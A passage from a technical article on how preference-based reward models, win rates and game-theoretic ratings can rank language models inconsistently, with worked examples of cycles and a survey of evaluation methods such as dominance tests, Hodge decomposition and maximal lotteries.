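where F_D(u(y)) is the win rate of y against D, as before. If λ is large, all rewards stay close to zero and the last term is close to one half. The reward is then approximately (F_D(u(y)) − ½)/λ. Averaging over a model's answers turns F_D into the model's win rate against D, so ranking models by mean reward is the same as ranking them by win rate against the training answers.

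The three models' win rates against three different sets of training answers are as follows.

| Source of the training answers | A | B | C | Highest mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% A, 10% B, 10% C | 50.2% | 54.4% | 44.0% | B |
| 10% A, 80% B, 10% C | 44.6% | 48.8% | 65.0% | C |
| 10% A, 10% B, 80% C | 57.2% | 34.8% | 51.0% | A |

The model with the highest mean reward is the one that beats whichever model supplies most of the training answers. The rater and the utilities are the same in every row.

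A developer who works in rounds could therefore go in a circle. While A is in use and supplies most of the data, the fitted reward favors B. After a switch to B, the reward fitted to the new data favors C, and after a switch to C, it favors A again. Each round's ranking is consistent, but it contradicts the rankings from other rounds. Munos and colleagues point out that a reward model needs refitting after each round because the training answers have changed. They suggest learning a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts which one a rater prefers. With enough data and a flexible enough model, its predictions don't depend on how often each answer appeared in training.

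A very weak penalty instead lets the rewards spread far apart, so nearly all the remaining loss comes from pairs of neighboring answers, which have the smallest gaps. The fit reduces this loss by making those gaps nearly equal. The five answers about the wine stain then get evenly spaced rewards whatever the source of the data, and the models rank C, B, A. This matches the order of the models' mean utilities only because the answers' utilities are evenly spaced too. If the best answer had utility 50 instead of 5, B would have by far the highest mean utility, but the fitted rewards would still put C first.

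### How the choice of pairs sets the gaps

Developers often build pairs by sampling several answers and keeping the best and the worst. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, study this method with an error-free rater. They first analyze a simpler version, where the preferred answer is the best of N draws from D and the rejected answer is the worst of N separate draws. Nobody compares these two answers directly, so the rejected one is sometimes better. These reversals keep the rewards finite, and the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly.

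For N = 2, their formula for the reward reduces to

r(y) = log(F_D(u(y)) / (1 − F_D(u(y)))),

which is the log odds of the answer's win rate against D. The resulting mean rewards put the same model first in each row of the table above. When C supplies 80% of the answers, for example, the means are 0.09 for A, 0.04 for C and −0.50 for B.

Developers usually take both answers from the same set of draws. The best-fitting rewards are again unbounded in this case. If the developer limits the size of the rewards, they approach those of the simpler version as N grows. When N = 2, the usual method is an ordinary comparison of two answers.

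The paper also shows that the gap between two answers grows with the share of D whose quality lies between them. It suggests that developers deliberately add answers of intermediate quality to widen the gap when a distinction matters after training. The gap can also widen by accident. Halpern and colleagues warn that language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, whose number can change the fitted rewards. Extra paraphrases of the advice to call a cleaner would widen the gap between the bleach advice and the usual method, which would lower A's mean reward relative to C's.

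### When the reward has the wrong order

A perfect Bradley–Terry fit doesn't guarantee that the reward even ranks answers correctly. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the preferred and rejected answers come from two separate distributions, p₊ and p₋, the formula fits exactly with the reward log(p₊(y)/p₋(y)). A developer can create such data without raters by labeling every answer from a strong model as preferred and every answer from a weak model as rejected.

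| Answer | Strong model | Weak model | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleach advice (utility 1) | 10% | 50% | −1.61 |
| Usual method with a warning (utility 4) | 80% | 40% | 0.69 |
| Best answer (utility 5) | 10% | 10% | 0 |

The reward measures how much an answer suggests that the strong model wrote it. The strong model dominates the weak one, but both give the best answer equally often, so that answer gets a lower reward than the merely good one.

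Reward models trained on real judgments also rank some answers in the wrong order, and selecting for high rewards makes these errors more common. In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) used an existing reward model to choose among answers from three language models. They used 512 stored answers to each of 1,319 test problems from GSM8K, a set of math word problems. As the number of answers to choose from (N) increased, the mean reward of the selected answers kept rising, but their accuracy peaked and then fell.

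These answers are either right or wrong, so the true win rates can't form a cycle. The mean reward ranks the values of N transitively, but in the wrong order beyond the peak. The researchers therefore estimate the true benefit of each N from separate data. Their rule picks the N with the highest lower confidence bound on the improvement over a single answer, and keeps N = 1 if no bound is above zero.

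### A correct reward and a losing model

Even a reward that puts answers in the right order, with the right gaps between them, can be higher for the model that loses more often. This happens in the earlier example from Munos and colleagues, where raters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and the three answers have rewards of 0, log 2 and log 9. The middle answer beats the worst with probability 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3 and the best with probability 2/(2 + 9) = 2/11.

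One model always gives the middle answer, and the other gives the worst answer two thirds of the time and the best answer one third of the time. The first model's win rate over the second is

2/3 · 2/3 + 1/3 · 2/11 = 50/99.

The second model still has the higher mean reward, because its best answer has a much higher reward than the middle one. But the best answer beats the middle one with a probability of only 9/11. The fitted reward here equals the true reward whatever the training data, so the disagreement comes entirely from averaging rewards in one case and chances of winning in the other.

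The example works only because Munos and colleagues restrict the developer to models that give the worst answer exactly twice as often as the best. Among these models, giving the middle answer more often always lowers the mean reward and wins more comparisons. Without the restriction, the developer would choose a model that always gives the best answer. This model has the highest possible mean reward, and it beats the middle answer 82% of the time and the worst 90% of the time, so no mixture of answers beats it.

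Zhang and Ranganath prove more generally that if raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and nothing restricts or penalizes the choice of model, training for a higher win rate leads to the same optimum against every opponent. The same is true with an error-free rater, because the highest-utility answer to any prompt at least ties with every other answer. Mean reward and win rate can therefore conflict only if the available models are limited in some way.

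Such limits are common. A developer who has to choose just one of A, B and C can't combine C's reliability with B's best answers. A language model in training also can't find the best answer to every prompt, and a change that improves some answers may make others worse.

### The penalty for leaving the reference model

The KL penalty is a softer restriction. Munos and colleagues give a two-step version of their example. The first step sets how often the model gives the middle answer, and the second sets how it divides the remaining cases between the other two. A heavy penalty in the second step for departing from a reference division of two to one keeps the available models close to the restricted family.

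In the standard pipeline, one penalty covers all answers. The model that maximizes the average of a score s(y) minus τ times the KL divergence is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(s(y)/τ).

Training multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the score, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The training goals in the rest of this section differ only in the score. The last column shows which of the three models would be best under each goal if these were the only options and there were no penalty.

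| Training goal | Score s(y) | Choice among A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Mean utility | u(y) | C |
| Mean fitted reward | r(y) | Depends on the training answers |
| Win rate against a fixed opponent μ | F_μ(u(y)) | B against A, C against B, A against C |
| Nash equilibrium | F_π(u(y)), where π is the trained model itself | A random mixture of all three |

If the score never decreases as utility increases, training moves probability from worse answers to better ones, so the trained model dominates its reference on every prompt. The reference then can't beat the trained model, and the two can't both belong to the same cycle of three. This result holds for exact solutions with correctly ordered scores, which real training only approximates, and it doesn't rule out cycles among models that start from different references.

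### Training against a fixed opponent

An unbounded reward can cancel the penalty. Azar and colleagues consider two answers, one of which always beats the other. The Bradley–Terry formula then requires an infinite difference in rewards, so the optimal model never gives the losing answer, however large the penalty's weight τ is. This does no harm if the losing answer really is worse, but a unanimous result may be due to chance. If raters prefer one answer 80% of the time, three comparisons will all favor it 51% of the time.

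According to Azar and colleagues, RLHF often avoids this problem because its reward models don't fit the data perfectly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, doesn't have this protection. As an alternative, they propose identity preference optimization (IPO), which uses the win rate against a fixed opponent as the score. A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so the penalty always has an effect.

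Suppose A is both the reference model and the opponent. A's good answer has a win rate of 0.70 against A, and its bleach advice has a win rate of 0.20. Training therefore multiplies the odds of the good answer by exp(0.5/τ). The share of bleach advice falls from 40% to 29% with τ = 1, and to 0.4% with τ = 0.1.

IPO doesn't need to estimate these win rates separately. For each pair in the data, it takes the factor by which training has changed the probability of the preferred answer and divides it by the same factor for the rejected one. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the loss as the squared difference between the logarithm of this ratio and 1/(2τ). IPO therefore has a finite target for the gap between the two answers, whereas DPO keeps pushing them apart.

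Under one fixed utility, IPO maximizes the average of F_μ(u(y)), so it ignores how much better or worse one answer is than another. Model D recommends a poisonous mixture 0.1% of the time and otherwise gives the answer of utility 4. If D is both the reference and the opponent, and τ = 1, IPO reduces the share of dangerous answers only to 0.06%, whether their utility is −1,000 or −1,000,000. Training on the true mean utility would remove almost all of them in either case.

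### Training for a Nash equilibrium

A model's win rate against one fixed opponent may not predict how it does against others. Munos and colleagues therefore treat training as a game between two models, where the model that produces the preferred answer wins. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. This game has an equilibrium in which both players use the same model, and no other model beats that model more than half the time. Adding a KL penalty for both players makes the equilibrium unique.

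On a single prompt with one fixed utility and no restriction or penalty, the equilibrium is to always give the best answer, which also maximizes mean utility. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the equilibrium has to be a mixture when no answer is preferred by a majority to all the others. An error-free rater with a fixed utility never creates that situation among single answers. But if the developer can choose only among A, B and C, the equilibrium mixes all three and has a lower mean utility than C alone.

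Munos and colleagues want a mixture for a different reason, which is that people disagree. In one example, three types of people rank three answers differently, and the majority preferences form a cycle. If the first type makes up about 30% of the population and the others 35% each, the fitted reward is slightly higher for the first answer, so maximizing it produces only that answer. The equilibrium gives the three answers 35%, 35% and 30% of the time. If the first type becomes slightly more common than the others, the reward-maximizing model switches completely to the second answer, while the equilibrium changes only a little.

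To find the equilibrium, the Nash-MD algorithm repeatedly trains the model against a blend of its current version and the reference model. After T steps, the KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). This guarantee covers models that can set each answer's probability separately, not the neural networks that developers use.

"Nash Learning from Human Feedback" also reports an experiment in which language models were trained to write summaries and a larger model, PaLM 2 Large, compared the results. A version of Nash-MD with a small share of the reference model in the blend beat every other model, including the conventional RLHF model, which it beat 59.8% of the time. But the RLHF model beat the starting model slightly more often than Nash-MD did (99.0% compared with 98.2%), so ranking the two by their win rates against the starting model would have reversed their order.

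The model trained only against the starting model beat it 94.3% of the time, the lowest rate of any trained model. The penalty may have kept it closer to the starting model, or the training may not have reached its optimum. Munos and colleagues did not tune the methods separately and don't claim the results show which is best. Zhang and Ranganath found more generally that how well training optimizes its objective predicts performance better than the choice of objective does.

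The comparisons also contain a cycle. The RLHF model beat a model trained by self-play 51.1% of the time, the self-play model beat a model averaged over many training steps 51.2% of the time, and the averaged model beat the RLHF model 51.0% of the time. Leads this small could easily be due to chance.

### Equilibria based on margins

A Nash equilibrium can be based on preference margins instead of win rates. Colaço Carr and colleagues define the game with a margin M(y, z), the amount of utility a user would give up to get y instead of z. If M depends only on which of the two wins, the equilibrium among A, B and C is a mixture. If M is the difference in utility, the equilibrium is C, because it has the highest mean utility.

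The margins don't have to come from a single utility, so the method can represent cyclic preferences. A user might, for example, prefer whichever robot is better on two out of three features, such as position, speed and stability. For systems that act over many steps, Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that, under a standard condition on the environment, an optimal policy needs only the current state, not the whole history. They also show that the exact solution can be computed in time polynomial in the number of states and actions, which puts the problem in the same complexity class as ordinary reward maximization.

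Using margins requires data on how much better one answer is than the other. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), raters also state how strongly they prefer an answer, and the reward model learns to match both the direction and the strength of the preference. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses indirect signs of strength, such as how long people take to choose. In its tests, this method recovered utility differences better than a Bradley–Terry fit and predicted new choices more accurately.

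## How can models be compared without being misled by cycles?

Cycles come from counting wins between pairs of models, so the surest way to avoid them is to score each output separately and compare the scores. An evaluator who has only pairwise judgments can compare every model with the same pool, publish the win rates for all pairs, or use a ranking method designed for cycles. These methods give different results for A, B and C because they measure different things.

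### Score outputs directly

A ranking by mean score is always transitive, which also saves trials. In Badithela and colleagues' procedure for robot policies, the evaluator first sets an acceptable probability of any ranking mistake and divides it among the pairs of policies. Each pair has a test that stays valid however often the evaluator checks the results. Once a test settles one pair, that pair's share of the allowed error passes to the undecided pairs, which then need less evidence.

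If one policy has a lower mean than a second, and the second has a lower mean than a third, the procedure ranks the first below the third without further trials. The procedure needed up to 50% fewer trials than other methods with similar guarantees. It requires a score with fixed upper and lower limits and tasks drawn independently from one distribution.

Estimating means can still require many answers. A and B differ by 0.1 in mean utility, and this gap reaches two standard errors only after about 1,600 answers from each model. B's 58% win rate over A is two standard errors above 50% after about 150 comparisons.

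### Count severe failures separately

Evaluators often test a language model by always choosing the most probable next word, which gives one fixed answer per prompt and can hide rare failures. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) compares that answer with eight randomly sampled ones to find prompts where the fixed answer is safe but at least one sampled answer is harmful. More capable models tended to have a larger share of their risk hidden in this way.

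If a model gives a harmful answer with probability q, the chance of seeing at least one harmful answer in k answers is 1 − (1 − q)^k. Model D recommends a poisonous mixture in 0.1% of its answers, so a set of eight answers would include that recommendation only 0.8% of the time. To rule out a failure rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about 3,000 answers without a failure.

When failures vary in severity, the evaluator can also average the scores of the worst outputs, such as the worst tenth. More elaborate statistics may add little. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) examined how quickly extreme toxicity scores become rarer in four language models. That rate showed no differences between the models beyond those already clear from their mean scores and the averages of their worst scores.

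### Test for dominance

A dominance test compares whole distributions. None of A, B and C first-order dominates another, but second-order dominance, a weaker condition, can still rank some of them. Model X second-order dominates Y if, for every share p, the average utility of the worst p of X's outputs is at least as high as that of the worst p of Y's.

| Outputs averaged | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
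| Worst 40% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Worst 70% | 2.29 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| All | 2.80 | 2.90 | 3.00 |

C has the highest average at every share, including those not in the table, so it second-order dominates both A and B. Neither A nor B dominates the other. Anyone for whom each extra point is worth no more than the last should therefore choose C, even though A beats it 60% of the time. This conclusion depends on the distances between scores. If the best answer had utility 50, B would have a higher mean than C, so C would no longer dominate B.

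Real samples rarely show perfect dominance, so *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023) measures how far a model falls short of it. For first-order dominance, the evaluator sorts each model's outputs from worst to best and compares them position by position. The violation ratio of X over Y is the sum of the squared gaps where Y is ahead, divided by the sum of all squared gaps. It is 0 if X dominates Y and 1 if Y dominates X. The evaluator then resamples the data to estimate the error in this ratio, and accepts "almost dominance" if the ratio is reliably below a chosen threshold.

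This relaxation can bring cycles back. The violation ratio is 0.37 for A over B, 0.37 for B over C and 0.27 for C over A. With a threshold of 0.4, one of those Nitsure and colleagues used, A almost dominates B, B almost dominates C and C almost dominates A. This cycle runs in the opposite direction to the win rates. To get a ranking, the researchers also average each model's ratios against all the others. The averages are 0.45 for C, 0.50 for B and 0.55 for A, so C ranks first because it has the lowest average. This ranking is transitive, but it depends on which models are included.

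Nitsure and colleagues applied their tests to 12 language models that had answered 5,000 instructions, combining eight automatic measures into one score. Flan-T5 came close to last in the dominance rankings but sixth by mean win rate. They explain that a win rate doesn't measure how bad a model's worst outputs are. However, their combined score also loses some of this information, because it replaces each measurement with its position among the pooled results of all 12 models. With only one measure, a model's average position would be its win rate against that pool.

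The test's starting assumption also matters. *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (2025) compares GPT-4o with people on two tests of emotion recognition. It assumes that GPT-4o dominates, fails to reject that assumption, and concludes that GPT-4o dominates. This is weak evidence, because a small sample can fail to reject almost any assumption. A stricter test assumes that there is no dominance and requires the data to disprove that.

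### When quality has several dimensions

If an evaluator measures several qualities, a majority vote among the measures can create a cycle, as *Beyond Arrow* found. Comparing models by dominance avoids such cycles without assigning fixed weights to the measures. Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, say that one method dominates another if its average utility is at least as high under every utility function consistent with the measurements. For measures that give only an order, such as ratings from 1 to 5, the utility function must preserve the order, but the distances between ratings can vary.

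They compared human writing with five ways of sampling text from Qwen 2.5 7B, using 50 prompts, an automatic score and ratings from two of the researchers. None of the five dominated the human writing. That result would no longer be statistically significant if more than one prompt came from a different distribution. The method often leaves several options unranked, which is correct when their order depends on how much each quality matters. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) develops another test for several measures, which accounts for how the measures vary together.

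### Compare every model with one stated pool

If raters can order outputs but not score them, the evaluator can compare every model with the same mixture of outputs. The Kruskal–Wallis test, a standard test for differences between several groups, does this by ranking all the outputs together and checking whether the models' average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. With 100 outputs from each model, the expected average ranks are 160.5 for C, 152.5 for A and 138.5 for B, where a higher rank is better. These correspond to win rates of 53.3%, 50.7% and 46.0% against an equal mixture of the three.

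The test can miss real differences between two models. Q, R and S all tie against their own mixture, so even a very large sample would give no reason to rank one above another. The result also depends on the pool, so an evaluator should publish the models in it, their exact versions and weights, and the prompts, and keep all of these fixed between rankings.

Using a pool on each prompt separately leaves some problems unsolved. *The Success-Odds* (Brunner, 2020) gives an example of three dice that form a cycle, and the example applies equally to two models on three prompts.

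| Prompt | Scores of the first model | Scores of the second model | First model's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 4, 5, 6, 7, 7 | 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9 | 57% |
| 2 | 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9 | 1, 2, 2, 8, 8, 9 | 57% |
| 3 | 1, 2, 2, 8, 8, 9 | 1, 4, 5, 6, 7, 7 | 57% |

The first model wins 57% of the time on every prompt, but the two models have the same distribution of scores over all three prompts combined. If scores mean the same thing on every prompt, the models are equally good. The evaluator can discover this only by comparing outputs across prompts, which raters may find difficult.

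### Publish the full table and measure its cyclic part

A table of all pairwise win rates lets readers check for cycles. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, reports these rates for four models. A judge compared each pair of ideas in both orders, and the researchers set aside the 250 of 1,200 cases in which the order changed the verdict. In the remaining cases, every model beat all those ranked below it. The same ranking appeared in all five batches of data and with a second judge, so a single ranking summarizes the results well.

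For less orderly tables, Hodge decomposition splits the margins (here, win rate minus loss rate) into a part that one score per model can explain and a cyclic part. If all pairs have equal weight, each model's score is its average margin over all the models, counting zero against itself. The scores are 0.067 for C, 0.013 for A and −0.080 for B. Subtracting each pair's score difference from its margin leaves the cyclic part.

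| Contest | Margin | Score difference | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 0.16 | −0.093 | 0.253 |
| C over B | 0.40 | 0.147 | 0.253 |
| A over C | 0.20 | −0.053 | 0.253 |

With three models, the cyclic part is the average margin around the cycle. The squared margins add up to 0.226, and the cyclic part accounts for 0.193 of that, or 85%. A leaderboard with only the three scores would therefore omit most of the information in the table.

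A cyclic part does not always produce a cycle. Singh and Davidov (2026) explain in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that a cycle occurs when the cyclic part dominates the score differences. In the table, the cyclic part of 0.253 outweighs both negative score differences, so all three margins are positive. If the cyclic part were only 0.05, B would lose to A and the cycle would disappear.

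The result also depends on the scale. Models that pass a test 90%, 50% and 10% of the time have margins of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. The first two margins sum to the third, so there is no cyclic part. Converting the same win rates to log odds, the scale that the Bradley–Terry formula uses, gives a cyclic part of 0.17 per contest. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) builds the decomposition into a Bradley–Terry model and estimates the scores and the cyclic part together.

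Chance alone can make a table look highly cyclic. If n models are equally good and every pair has the same number of comparisons, the cyclic part makes up about 1 − 2/n of the squared margins on average. That is a third for three models but 90% for 20, because a large table has many more pairs than scores. An evaluator should therefore report the uncertainty as well as the share. With 100 comparisons per pair, the cyclic part of 0.253 has a standard error of about 0.056, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

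### Use a ranking designed for cycles

A maximal lottery is a random mixture of models that no single model beats more than half the time. If one model beats all the others, it gets all the weight. In a cycle of three, each model's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. Margins of 0.40 between B and C, 0.20 between A and C, and 0.16 between A and B give A a weight of 0.53, B 0.26 and C 0.21.

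The model with the lowest mean utility therefore gets the most weight. A's weight is also a poor measure of A's quality because it depends on how often C beats B. If C beat B 60% of the time instead of 70%, A's weight would fall to 0.36. The lottery is useful to someone who must choose a model before an opponent does and wants to avoid losing more often than not, but it doesn't identify the most helpful model.

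Nash averaging turns the same idea into ratings. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes each model's rating as its expected result against an equilibrium mixture, with the most evenly spread mixture used if there are several. A, B and C all break even against this mixture, so they tie. A copy of A with 0.1 subtracted from every output would get a rating of −0.27 and no weight in the mixture, even though it beats C 60% of the time.

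Adding copies of a model doesn't distort the results of either method. If someone enters two exact copies of A, the three identical models share A's weight of 0.53, and nothing changes for B and C. The same copies would move B from last place to first in a ranking by average win rate.

Soft Condorcet Optimization, which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead looks for the order that contradicts the fewest comparisons. It replaces the count of contradictions with a smooth approximation, so that a computer can search efficiently when there are many models. With 100 comparisons per pair, the order A, C, B contradicts 128 of the 300 results, the fewest possible. It agrees with A's win over C and C's win over B, and contradicts only B's win over A, the narrowest of the three. A model that beats all the others always comes first under this criterion. But copies can still change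 the order. If two copies of A are added and compared as often as the other models, the order with the fewest contradictions puts B first, then A and its copies, then C.

### Let the choice of tasks respond to the models

Game-theoretic ratings can also handle repeated prompts. Marris and colleagues add a third player, who chooses tasks and earns more when the two chosen models perform differently. Their algorithm looks for a joint distribution of models and tasks that minimizes the most any player could gain by changing strategy. It fixes the ratings this step determines, then repeats the step for the rest. A model's deviation rating is what a player would gain by always switching to that model, and it is never above zero.

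GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for first place on 18 tasks from the LiveBench benchmark. Each did well on a different one of the tasks that separated the top models. A tie is reasonable if nobody knows which tasks matter most, but a developer who needs a model for one of these tasks should look at that task's results.

In *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) tested a related method on 17 models and 500 prompts, then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. Gemini had fallen well down the Elo ranking after 250 prompts were added, but it stayed first in the equilibrium rankings even after 500 were added. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge, so its first place may partly reflect a preference for its own answers.

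Ignoring repeated prompts is not always desirable. If half of all users ask for help with code, a fair measure of usefulness should give code half the weight, however similar the requests are. Repetition is a problem when it comes from manipulation or careless sampling. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring repeated votes conflicts with the spirit of voting theory. Their method also requires results for every pair of models on every prompt. With eight judgments per pair on each prompt, this experiment required 544,000 in total.

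### Give each model more than one score

A statistical model can represent cycles if it gives each competitor several scores. The Blade-Chest model, which Chen and Joachims published in 2016, gives each one an ordinary score s, a "blade" and a "chest". The blade and chest can be lists of numbers, but one number each is enough here. The log odds that X beats Y are

chest(X) · blade(Y) − chest(Y) · blade(X) + s(X) − s(Y).

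If the ordinary scores are equal, the following values reproduce the win rates of 58%, 70% and 60%.

| Model | Chest | Blade |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −1.16 | −0.32 |
| C | −1.16 | 0.41 |

This perfect fit is no evidence that the formula is right, because six adjustable numbers can reproduce any three win rates strictly between 0 and 1. Evidence for such a model has to come from how well it predicts comparisons that were not used to fit it.

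In *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, Makhijani and Ugander (2018) propose an alternative that gives each competitor three scores. Random noise affects each score, and the competitor ahead on at least two wins. They tested both approaches on simulated rolls of dice with the same numbers as Q, R and S. After 10,000 games, each approach predicted held-out results with an error of about 0.01 on the paper's error scale. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit would give the three dice equal scores and have an error of about 0.045 even with unlimited data.

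Models that can represent cycles are harder to fit. Makhijani and Ugander prove that the log-likelihood of such a model cannot be concave. Concavity would guarantee that any peak the fitting process finds is the highest, so without it the evaluator has to repeat the fit from different starting points and compare the results. To see why concavity rules out cycles, suppose the log-likelihood is concave, X beats Y, and Y beats Z. Averaging the scores in these two contests gives a contest in which the first side still wins more than half the time. Y's scores appear equally on both sides and cancel, so X must beat Z.

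The benefit on real data varies. Across nine data sets from elections, joke ratings and a fighting game, the three-score model's error was about a third lower than Blade-Chest's on joke ratings, but the two performed similarly on most of the others. On Arena votes, Bakshi and colleagues found almost no improvement from allowing cycles. The three-score model can also represent cycles with win rates close to 100%, above the 75% limit for independent draws on one prompt.

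### Matching the method to the question

| Method | Question it answers | Data it requires | Result for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean utility | Which model is best on average? | Scores with meaningful distances | C, B, A |
| Severe failure rate | How often does a model cause serious harm? | Many outputs per prompt and a definition of serious harm | A gives the bleach advice 40% of the time, B and C never |
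| First-order dominance | Is one model at least as good at every quality threshold? | Many outputs in a common order | No model dominates |
| Second-order dominance | Is one model better for anyone who avoids risk? | Many outputs with numerical scores | C dominates A and B |
| Win rate against a pool | Which model does best against these opponents? | Comparisons with a fixed, published pool | C, A, B for an equal mixture |
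| Hodge decomposition | How much of the table can one score per model not explain? | Win rates for all pairs, with their uncertainty | 85% |
| Maximal lottery | Which mixture does no single model usually beat? | Win rates for all pairs | A 0.53, B 0.26, C 0.21 |
| Nash averaging | How does each model do against an equilibrium mixture? | Win rates for all pairs | All tie |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | Which order contradicts the fewest comparisons? | Comparisons or rankings that cover the models | A, C, B |
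| Deviation ratings | Which models do best when the tasks separate strong competitors? | Results for every model on every task | All tie on one prompt if payoffs are win rates |
| Several scores per model | Who is likely to win a particular contest? | Many comparisons, with some held out for testing | Reproduces all three win rates |
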